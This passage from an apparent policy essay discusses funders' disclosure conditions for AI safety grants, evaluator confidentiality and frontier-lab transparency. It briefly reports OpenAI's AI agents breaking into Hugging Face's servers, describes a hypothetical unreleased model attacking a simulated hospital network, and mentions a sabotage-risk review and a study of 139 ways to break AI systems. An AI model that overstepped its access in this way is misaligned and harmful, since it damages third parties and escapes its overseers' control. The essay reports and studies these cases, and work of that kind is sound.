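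Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, let applicants decline the terms on the application form and remain eligible for money. This avoids deterring applicants, but the terms then bind only people who don't much mind them. If the funders published how many applicants declined, and what those who accepted and those who declined later released, outsiders would at least learn how unpopular such terms are. They wouldn't learn how well the terms work, because the people who accepted them were probably more open to begin with.

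In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute required grantees under its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* to make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. The institute could suspend payments if a grantee's quarterly progress figures were late or poor, but it attached this penalty to reports that only the institute would see, not to the duty to publish.

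The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, ties payment more closely to work in its later grants. The standard agreement for the Alignment Project, published by the institute's parent department, DSIT, has a payment schedule with a space for the deliverables due each month. DSIT pays only after the grantee has done the work. It can demand the whole grant back after a serious breach, but if the breach can be fixed, it must first give the grantee a chance to do so. It can also audit the grantee for seven years after the grant. These powers are stronger than those most of the science funders had.

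The agreement doesn't require grantees to publish results; it only allows research grantees to charge publishing costs to the grant. The department may publish the agreement itself, with confidential parts removed, and receives a licence to reproduce and publish the grantee's work to support other projects. It could therefore publish some results itself, much as Britain's health research programme does, but it doesn't have to.

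A funder could turn this agreement into a disclosure holdback by listing a public dataset as a deliverable, without changing any clauses. Timing would be the main difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends a length of four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and the agreement lasts only as long as the funding, so many papers would come out after the last payment.

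Coefficient's terms are harder to judge because it doesn't appear to publish a standard grant agreement. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research in 2025 covers 21 research areas in detail but doesn't mention a duty to publish, share data or use an open licence, and neither does its 2024 call for work on AI governance. Individual agreements may contain such duties. The 2025 call also limits indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, so a group that wants to hire someone to document its data should list that person as a direct cost.

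Schmidt Sciences prefers to make gifts rather than grants, according to its guidance to applicants in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). It makes gifts through a simple letter, and they generally involve less reporting than grants. This suits universities, but a short gift letter is unlikely to contain a detailed disclosure condition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023. Manifund reports that the fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. If so, any terms it set will apply to few new grantees. Manifund also reports that the Foresight Institute, which typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, requires grantees in its programme on AI for science and safety to open-source all funded work. None of these funders appears to have published the share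 of its grantees that comply with its conditions.

### FrontierMath: a contract that hid the funder

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

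The following month, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding or access to the problems until around the launch of o3. He thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI kept back a set for checking.

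There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. Readers could see the score and read the paper, but they were less able to judge the result because they didn't know that OpenAI, which announced the score, had also commissioned the test and seen most of the answers.

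A philanthropic funder might have prevented this. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was already a major donor to Epoch AI. If it had forbidden its grantees to sign contracts that require them to hide a sponsor, Epoch AI could have told OpenAI that its grant didn't allow the restriction. OpenAI might then have dropped the restriction or hired somebody else.

But the philanthropic funder's condition would have had to cover the whole organization, because OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath. A rule about all of a grantee's contracts fits most naturally in an unrestricted grant, though funders tend to attach the fewest conditions to those grants. Epoch AI's current pledge on industry agreements covers the problem, as long as Epoch AI keeps it.

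### What the funders disclose about themselves

Open Philanthropy once published long explanations of its grants. In a September 2016 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, said it was cutting back because detailed write-ups took a lot of staff time and brought in less useful criticism than he had hoped. This is a serious argument against public reporting, and aid charities had a similar experience when nobody used their data. The argument is weaker for evaluations, because a rival group can rerun the test, than for a funder's reasoning, which outsiders can seldom check.

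EA Funds made a similar retreat in 2021, and its Long-Term Future Fund has since also fallen behind on basic reporting. The fund's last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund. As of November 1, the public database showed $0.69 million of grants from the old fund in 2026, while EA Funds' chart showed $1.52 million. The new fund has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of the year.

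Some larger funders disclose less. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme on risks from AI, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, has made more than 150 grants. Manifund estimates that they total $47 million but can itemize only 9% of that.

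Manifund itself is much more open, though small. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from a programme in which selected experts each get a budget to give away. For recent grants, readers can see who gave what to whom and when, and for the larger ones they can usually read why. The AI researcher Neel Nanda began his explanation of a $200,000 grant with "I asked Forethought to apply." Readers can tell from this that the grant wasn't an open competition, which they couldn't learn from a database of names and sums.

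Applicants to Manifund must also post their proposals publicly. Manifund still funded about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, so the requirement doesn't deter everyone, but nobody can count the people who didn't apply because of it.

### A sample condition for a $1 million grant

Suppose a funder gives a group $1 million for a year to test whether new AI models can break into company networks. The six clauses below are a draft for that grant. The costs are estimates, and a lawyer would need to tighten the wording.

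> 1. The grantee will publish its test plan, its report, the code and tasks needed to rerun the tests, the model outputs behind every reported score, and the names of everyone who paid for the work or saw the tasks in advance. It will not sign any contract that prevents this.

One reason to name each output is that the Exxon Valdez council got poor results from a vaguer request. The list of sponsors and the rule about contracts are responses to the FrontierMath case. The test plan is modeled on trial registration, for which the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. It guards against dropped tests, which the holdback alone might not prevent. Writing the plan and the list should take about two days, or $1,500. It is a guess that companies will keep working with evaluators who can't hide their sponsors.

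> 2. The grantee will register the plan publicly before the first test. It will deposit everything else in a named repository, under a permanent identifier, when it releases any result or 90 days after the last test, whichever comes first. The funder will reimburse up to $30,000 of the cost of preparing the files.

There is a good case for depositing data in a repository early, because authors who offer data on request seldom send them, and files get lost when people leave. The 90-day deadline is a guess. Google.org's three-month deadline is a precedent, but there are no results from it yet.

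The reimbursement has some theoretical support. *The Paradox of Competition*, which simulates competing research teams, suggests that funders' incentives alone are unlikely to spread data sharing unless somebody also lowers its costs, according to the abstract in a post by Bailey. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but ASAP also combined money and help with strict checks. The funder should reimburse actual spending, because a group that could keep the $30,000 would still gain by doing the job badly.

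> 3. At least 15 working days before the deadline, the grantee will send the files to a checker paid by the funder. The checker will list anything missing and try to reproduce one randomly chosen result.

ASAP's experience supports the list of missing items. Its software for this costs about $330 per article at full use, plus staff time. ASAP hasn't tried the rerun, which might take a checker five days at $1,000 a day and $2,000 of computing, or $7,000 in total. If the company has changed or withdrawn the model by then, the checker can't repeat the test but can still recalculate the score from the saved outputs.

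> 4. The funder will pay the last $100,000 within 10 working days of the checker's approval. If the files fail, the grantee may correct and resubmit them.

The holdback is about the same share of the grant as Wellcome's, which may have helped raise compliance. In the earlier example, where the group paid for the clean-up itself and had nothing to hide, a $100,000 holdback was enough if the chance of catching a useless folder was at least 0.29. With a $50,000 holdback, the chance would have to be at least 0.58, so a funder with a dependable checker can use a smaller holdback.

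Late payment hurts small groups. The AI Security Institute used to make grantees wait until the end of a project for their money, but now pays monthly in arrears to ease their cash flow. For a group that spends $1 million a year, a $100,000 holdback is about five weeks' costs. Borrowing that much for four months at 10% interest would cost about $3,300, if a bank would lend it. Any figure for the holdback is a guess, but it should probably be smaller for groups without reserves.

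> 5. The grantee may withhold an item if it publicly logs the kind of item, the reason for withholding it and a date for reconsidering, and deposits a sealed copy with a third party the funder has approved. An accepted exception does not delay payment.

This clause lets grantees refuse honestly instead of making empty promises. The acceptable reasons need separate discussion. A typical exception might take a day to write up and file, costing $700. Whether the clause would work is largely a guess, since nobody appears to have tested a public log like this. A group could also use the clause to hide an embarrassing result.

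> 6. The funder will publish a table listing, for every grant, each output due, the date the grantee delivered it, any exceptions, and the date of the final payment.

Such a table would let outsiders notice breaches and would expose a funder that paid for missing work. It would also show whom the funder had penalized, which NIH and Wellcome kept private. Publicity may help, since medical funders improved their policies after campaigners scored them. Updating the table should take half a day and cost $500 per grant.

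| Clause | Estimated cost | Evidence | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named outputs | $1,500 | Fair | Companies will accept open sponsorship |
| Place and date | $30,000 | Good for early deposit | 90 days is long enough |
| Check before publication | $7,000 | Good for listing gaps | Rerunning one result is practical |
| Holdback | $3,300 | Fair | $100,000 is the right size |
| Logged exceptions | $700 | Weak | Groups won't abuse them |
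| Public table | $500 | Weak to fair | People will read it |

The total is $43,000, or 4.3% of the grant, and most of it pays for making the files usable. Documenting a messy project could easily cost twice as much.

Coefficient would need about four full-time checkers if they spent five days on each of the 189 grants its main AI fund lists for 2025. That would cost $1.3 million, or 0.4% of the $324.3 million the grants are worth. The real cost would be lower, because many of these grants pay for courses, events or salaries and produce nothing to rerun. If Coefficient is short of staff, it could hire outside checkers, as long as they didn't compete with the groups they checked.

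A funder of this size could also test the holdback, which is the least certain clause. It could give 100 research grantees the same duties, help and checks, and apply the holdback to 50 of them chosen at random. If 85% of those 50 passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 60% of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Such a result would be better evidence about holdbacks than medical funders have produced in twenty years.

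## What a condition should leave private

The sample condition lets a grantee withhold an item if it logs a reason, but it doesn't specify which reasons a funder should accept. Four are worth considering: a finding could help someone cause harm, a company may have supplied information in confidence, a disclosure could expose a person, or it could take more work than a small team can spare. No single rule suits all four. For example, a software flaw becomes fairly safe to describe once it has been fixed, but a whistleblower's name may never be safe to publish.

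### Findings that could help someone cause harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, took this worry unusually far. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explains that MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

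MIRI feared that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI. If its insights were like interval arithmetic, it would want to spread them widely. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. But its insights might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Publishing an insight of that kind might do harm, and MIRI didn't think it could tell in advance which kind it had. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas they would first have to check for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

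The worry is reasonable, but it applies to nearly any good idea about AI, so it can't help a funder decide what a grantee may withhold. Some of MIRI's other reasons had nothing to do with danger. It wanted to save the time that write-ups took, and it thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. It conceded that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with researchers elsewhere. The policy must also have made it harder for donors to judge whether the research was going well. MIRI has since turned towards policy work and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes.

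*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, offers a more usable test: whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. That depends partly on whether defenders can act on the information and whether attackers would discover it anyway. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, but the paper warns against assuming the same of AI research. Individual researchers may misjudge this on their own. Partnership on AI's white paper *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* treats the problem as one for the whole research community.

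### Information that companies share in confidence

People who test unreleased AI models need access that only the developer can give. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the researchers on an evaluation may know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to a model, because people can then work out which models it can access. It eventually publishes much of its methodology and many of its tasks.

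Britain's AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods private so that nobody could manipulate its tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results. Its first results, in May 2024, referred to the five models it tested as red, purple, green, blue and yellow (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024), so readers couldn't tell which company had built the model with the weakest safeguards.

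The sample condition creates a risk of manipulation because it requires grantees to publish the tasks needed to rerun their tests, and developers could then train future models on those tasks. A funder should let evaluators keep some tasks private, as long as the checker sees them.

Confidentiality is harder to justify when it gives a company control over what the evaluator writes. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed at the top of its public report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of them affected the conclusions. Outsiders have to take METR's word for this, and they knew to ask only because METR had disclosed the arrangement. A funder could reasonably let an evaluator keep a company's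 training methods secret, but not the company's right to approve the text.

### People who could lose their jobs

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, other employees may now be warier of talking to evaluators.

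A condition that made evaluators publish their interview notes would give the employees they interview another reason to keep quiet. Removing names may not protect a source if only three people at the company could have known a fact. A grantee should therefore be free to leave out any detail that could identify someone, even from a sealed copy held by a third party, since a court could order the third party to hand it over. Users' private conversations with a chatbot need similar care, although a group that studies them can usually publish totals.

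SB 53, California's frontier AI law, takes a similar approach. It exempts certain employees' reports about catastrophic risks from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the attorney general must instead publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify anyone.

### The burden on a team of five

American scientists who led federally funded projects estimated in 2012 that administration took 42% of their time on those projects, according to Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing*. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which ran the survey, reports 13,453 respondents, or 26% of those asked. Scientists who resented paperwork may have been more likely to respond. By 2018 the figure was 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to a presentation published by the National Academies.

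These figures are a poor measure of the time disclosure takes, because they include every other kind of administration. Grant applications alone took 15.4% of the scientists' time in 2012, more than any other task. But the figures suggest that the leader of a small group may have little time for a new duty.

For a group of five, the sample condition would take about 43 days of work a year: two for the test plan and the list of sponsors, 40 for preparing the files, and one for filing an exception. If each person works 220 days a year, that is about 4% of the group's 1,100 working days. The group could manage that on average, but much of the work would probably fall on whoever wrote the code, and that person could lose two months of research. Reimbursing the cost helps only if the group can find somebody else to do the work. A funder could employ a few data specialists and lend them to its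 smaller grantees. Scientists in the 2012 survey thought better administrative support could cut their time on paperwork by a quarter.

In the National Academies' figures, scientists funded by several agencies had a heavier workload. Funders of AI safety could avoid adding to it by agreeing on one format for deposits. They could also ask less of recipients of small grants, since a $43,000 cost would use up 86% of a $50,000 grant, though a smaller project would have fewer files to prepare. Similarly, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare smaller startups, and the final law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

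If a requirement places a heavy burden on a grantee, the funder has good reason to simplify it, pay for the work or allow more time, but seldom to let the grantee keep a finding secret permanently.

### How exceptions become the usual way out

Secrecy also protects weak work, because a group whose test contained a coding error could call its files too dangerous to publish, and outsiders could not check. Filing an exception also costs far less than cleaning up files, so a group that paid for its own clean-up and expected nobody to question the exception would save money by filing one. A holdback would deter this only if the funder caught false claims about as often as it would have to catch useless folders.

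Governments also withhold results for reasons other than danger. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a US government exercise that found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The government didn't publish the study, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Because the study described attacks, an exception for dangerous findings would have given the government a respectable excuse to withhold it.

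A grantee can create its own exception by signing a confidentiality agreement and then citing a legal duty to honour it. Martinez describes a related problem for AI developers, whose agreements with outside evaluators and other partners may conflict with their duties under SB 53. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* would allow delays or limits on publication only for a live security flaw, a risk that nobody can yet reduce, or a breach of privacy or licensing obligations. That list rightly excludes embarrassment, but "licensing obligations" could still cover a contract that the grantee chose to sign.

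The funder therefore has to set limits before the grantee signs. The sample condition forbids any contract that prevents the listed disclosures. This is probably too strict, because it could rule out most tests of unreleased models. A narrower rule would let a contract keep a company's technical details private and delay naming the company. The contract would still have to let the grantee disclose who paid, who could approve the text and whether anyone had removed anything from it.

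### Sharing less, later or with fewer people

A trusted reviewer can check what the public can't see. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, along with the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how its models differed. METR (2026) reviewed the full version of a later report in the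 same way.

Such a review is better evidence than a company's own assurance, but the reviewer needs the company's cooperation. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymize information about themselves, or withdraw silently partway through. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgement. A funder that pays the reviewer could require it to report any withdrawal, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

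Funders themselves are usually poor reviewers. They may lack the expertise, and a grantee will worry that the funder will remember its failures when the grant is up for renewal. A company may also distrust a funder whose donors have invested in the company's rivals.

Delaying publication works well when someone can use the time to reduce the danger. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems no longer recognized them. They spent 10 months working in confidence on better screening and published only after companies had widely adopted it, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. *Science* rejected their first submission because it described the work too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it, The Tech (2025) reports.

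They limited access to the most sensitive material. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Scientists who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant it. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another organization will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system. Few AI safety groups could afford that, but a large funder could pay for one such archive for all its grantees.

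Grantees can also release the basic facts first. After the Hugging Face incident, METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months but that a narrower one could inform the public sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A grantee that has to keep something private can still disclose that it is withholding it. SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of and reason for each redaction in their published safety documents, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years. The sample condition's public log applies much the same idea to grantees.

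Funding and contracts rarely need an exception to disclosure rules. METR names many of its funders, states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and discloses its free use of their models and a small contract with the European AI Office. It can do this without revealing how a model works.

### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose the group of five tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The model breaks into a simulated hospital network through a software flaw that nobody knew about, and its outputs contain a working attack. If the funder released the $100,000 only on publication, it would be paying the group to publish something dangerous.

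The software industry already has a convention, which Anthropic explains, of disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. But the convention doesn't deal with the capability, because the model can still find other flaws after the hospitals have fixed this one.

The public might not learn of the capability from the developer either. SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly covers events that have already caused harm. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a model, but they send their summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to the state's emergency office. A company could therefore use this model internally for years without telling the public what it can do.

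A developer can disclose a capability without revealing how to carry out the attack. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published examples but withheld details that would put users at risk. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the model's results in hacking challenges and simulated attacks. However, Anthropic made its disclosure voluntarily, which the developer in the invented case might not do.

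The funder could agree on a schedule like this before the tests begin:

| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | The developer and the maker of the hospital software | The full finding |
| Within a week | An independent reviewer | The full finding, with a sealed copy of the files |
| Within two weeks | The funder | Whether the reviewer accepts the reason for withholding |
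| The next quarterly log | The public | That the group has withheld a dangerous result, and when it will reconsider |
| 45 days after a patch, or 90 days after discovery | The public | The software flaw |
| When the developer releases the model, or after six months | The public | The developer's name, the score and the type of attack |
| When the reviewer judges it safe | Approved researchers, and later the public | The model's outputs and the code |

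The funder would pay the holdback once the reviewer accepted the reason. The log would be quarterly because an entry on the day of the discovery could reveal which model the group was testing. Six months is a guess, and the reviewer could extend it only by logging a new reason each time.

The schedule doesn't cover a developer that ignores the finding and prepares to release the model anyway. The group would then need to warn someone with the power to act, such as a government agency, but its confidentiality agreement might forbid that. The funder should therefore require the agreement to permit such a warning. Some companies will refuse access on those terms, and the group will lose the chance to find other dangers in their models. A funder should probably accept that loss, because otherwise the group could discover that a model was about to put hospitals at risk and be allowed to tell only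 the company that had decided to release it.

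## Frontier labs: how much a funder can ask

A funder that insists on open terms can influence an evaluator that needs its money, but frontier labs get their money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving describes the $160 million for Resolution as its largest AI safety grant. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Those sums are very large for philanthropy but not for the companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO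 at $83 per share* (2026).

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, a total that seems to include the $110 billion from SoftBank, NVIDIA and Amazon. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, adds that investors sent it another $11 billion in November and may provide up to $9 billion more. Its net revenue was reportedly running at $50 billion a year at the end of September. At these rates, the two companies take in as much as the main philanthropic sums within hours or days:

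| Philanthropic sum | Amount | Anthropic takes in as much in | OpenAI takes in as much in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI | $30 million | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution | $160 million | 17 hours | 28 hours |
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments in August 2026 | $352 million | 38 hours | 62 hours |
| Coefficient's expected AI safety commitments for 2026 | $1 billion | 4.5 days | 7.3 days |

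Anthropic and OpenAI can't treat their revenue as spare cash, because both have promised to spend heavily on computing. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, and Deutscher puts OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. Both companies therefore badly need outside money, but in amounts that no philanthropist can supply. Coefficient's whole $1 billion would cover about 0.1% of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

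### What a grant could buy from a lab

In the decision model, a grantee discloses when C ≤ p × L + B. Suppose a funder offered Anthropic $160 million to publish the results of all its safety tests, including the embarrassing ones. Suppose also, in the funder's favour, that it pays only after a perfect check, so p = 1. If the company sees no benefit of its own in publishing, B = 0, and it has reason to accept only if it expects disclosure to cost no more than $160 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and losing a few large customers could cost the company more.

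The grant is also small relative to the share price. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the grant is worth 0.9 cents a share. If investors expected the test results to lower the price by one cent, they would be better off without the grant. A 10% holdback would put only $16 million at stake, which is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

The company can also avoid the conditions by declining the grant. Celera likewise took no money from the public genome project's funders, so it did not have to follow their data rules.

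The model treats a company as one decision-maker, which makes the funder's position look slightly worse than it is. A research team inside a lab may have a useful dataset that nobody objects to releasing but nobody has time to prepare. If the preparation would cost $50,000, an outside grant could cover it, much as mandates helped busy professors deposit papers. But a funder that buys disclosure from labs will mostly get things they don't mind publishing.

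Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. A total of $30 billion over five years would average $6 billion a year, or about 7% of Anthropic's current revenue. An offer of that size would matter to a lab, but funders would have to give all the money to one company and leave nothing for the groups that check the company's work.

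### The grant that came with a board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to influence a lab through a grant. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the research its money would pay for.

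Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. But he thought that the money meant little to OpenAI, and that OpenAI gained the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had something valuable to withhold, but it gave its endorsement on the day it announced the grant, and a funder can't easily give an endorsement in stages.

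Recollections in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggest that OpenAI didn't depend on the money. According to one, Sam Altman would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy involved but didn't press for the grant. A commenter wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. The commenter also found it hard to establish what difference any one director makes. The comment is weak evidence of influence because it describes what Karnofsky tried to do, not what OpenAI did as a result.

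The commenter was also unsure what anyone could legally share about the board's work. Directors see a company's private information and generally have to keep it confidential, so the seat may have made OpenAI more transparent to its funder but not to the public.

Personal ties make the effect even harder to isolate. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would probably have discussed safety with OpenAI's staff even without a board seat. These ties might also have made it awkward for Open Philanthropy to withhold money if OpenAI had ignored him, which would lower p in the model.

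### What labs disclose without a grant condition

Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These scores aren't directly comparable from one year to the next, though Wan and colleagues interpret them as progress followed by a retreat.

In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had made public. In 2024 they used the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, and on average each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from asking companies for information, which they disclosed without a grant or a legal duty.

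For 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall from 2024. That share is approximate because the 2024 average included five companies that the researchers didn't score in 2025.

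Other evidence suggests that some of the retreat was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile one for it, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet, so the scores may not describe the companies' current practices.

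The 2024 edition of the index probably got more new information out of these companies than any grant condition has. A philanthropist could fund the index every year and ask the researchers to keep a core set of indicators unchanged, so that readers could tell whether companies had become more open. But a rater's only leverage over a company is a poor score, and that leverage evidently weakened between 2024 and 2025.

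### Making evaluators publish their terms of access

A funder has far more power over the organizations that test labs' models than over the labs themselves. Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. It could require any grantee that evaluates a lab's models to publish its terms of access, including which version it tested and for how long, what the lab could remove from the report, and who had to approve the text.

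The company still decides who gets access to its model, internal documents and staff, and the funder can withhold money only from the evaluator. The condition will therefore work only if the company wants the evaluation more than it minds outsiders knowing the terms.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text on GPT-5, and METR reported this, so such disclosure is possible. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract hid OpenAI's role, so a funder might not want to leave disclosure to each evaluator. But METR and Epoch AI made separate decisions about separate projects, and we can't infer from them how companies would respond to a standing rule.

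A company might choose another evaluator. Suppose three organizations could credibly test a model and the company needs only one of them. If a funder requires open terms from one, the company can easily go to either of the others. If funders require open terms from all three, the company has to accept them, find a government institute or commercial tester that the funders don't pay, or release the model without an outside test. Releasing without a test is a realistic option, because Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

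Several funders agreeing on a few modest terms would therefore work better than one funder demanding a great deal. Publicly disclosing the company's power to edit a report seems a good place to start, since it reveals no technical secrets.

### What the OpenAI dismissals show about evaluators' information

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, also matters to evaluators, who get some of their information from a company's employees. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1, about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. The three were dismissed allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

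The three deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no more details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Chan reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

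OpenAI says that the three broke its information policies, which it called a significant breach of trust, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. It didn't specify what information it meant, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers' work with evaluators required them to share information that they had to protect under another company policy.

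The researchers wrote that communications about the firings "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They aren't neutral witnesses, since the company has just dismissed them. But if they are right, an evaluator could keep the same formal access and still learn less, because employees would answer only the questions the evaluator thought to ask.

A funder could ask its grantees to negotiate some protection for company employees who speak to the evaluator. The published terms could list which employees may speak and on what subjects, and commit the company not to punish them for doing so. If the company later dismissed one of them over a permitted conversation, outsiders could check its explanation against those terms. However, the company might name only two or three trusted managers.

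California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. It doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator, so a contract with the evaluator may be the best place to protect them.

### The OpenAI Foundation and other owners

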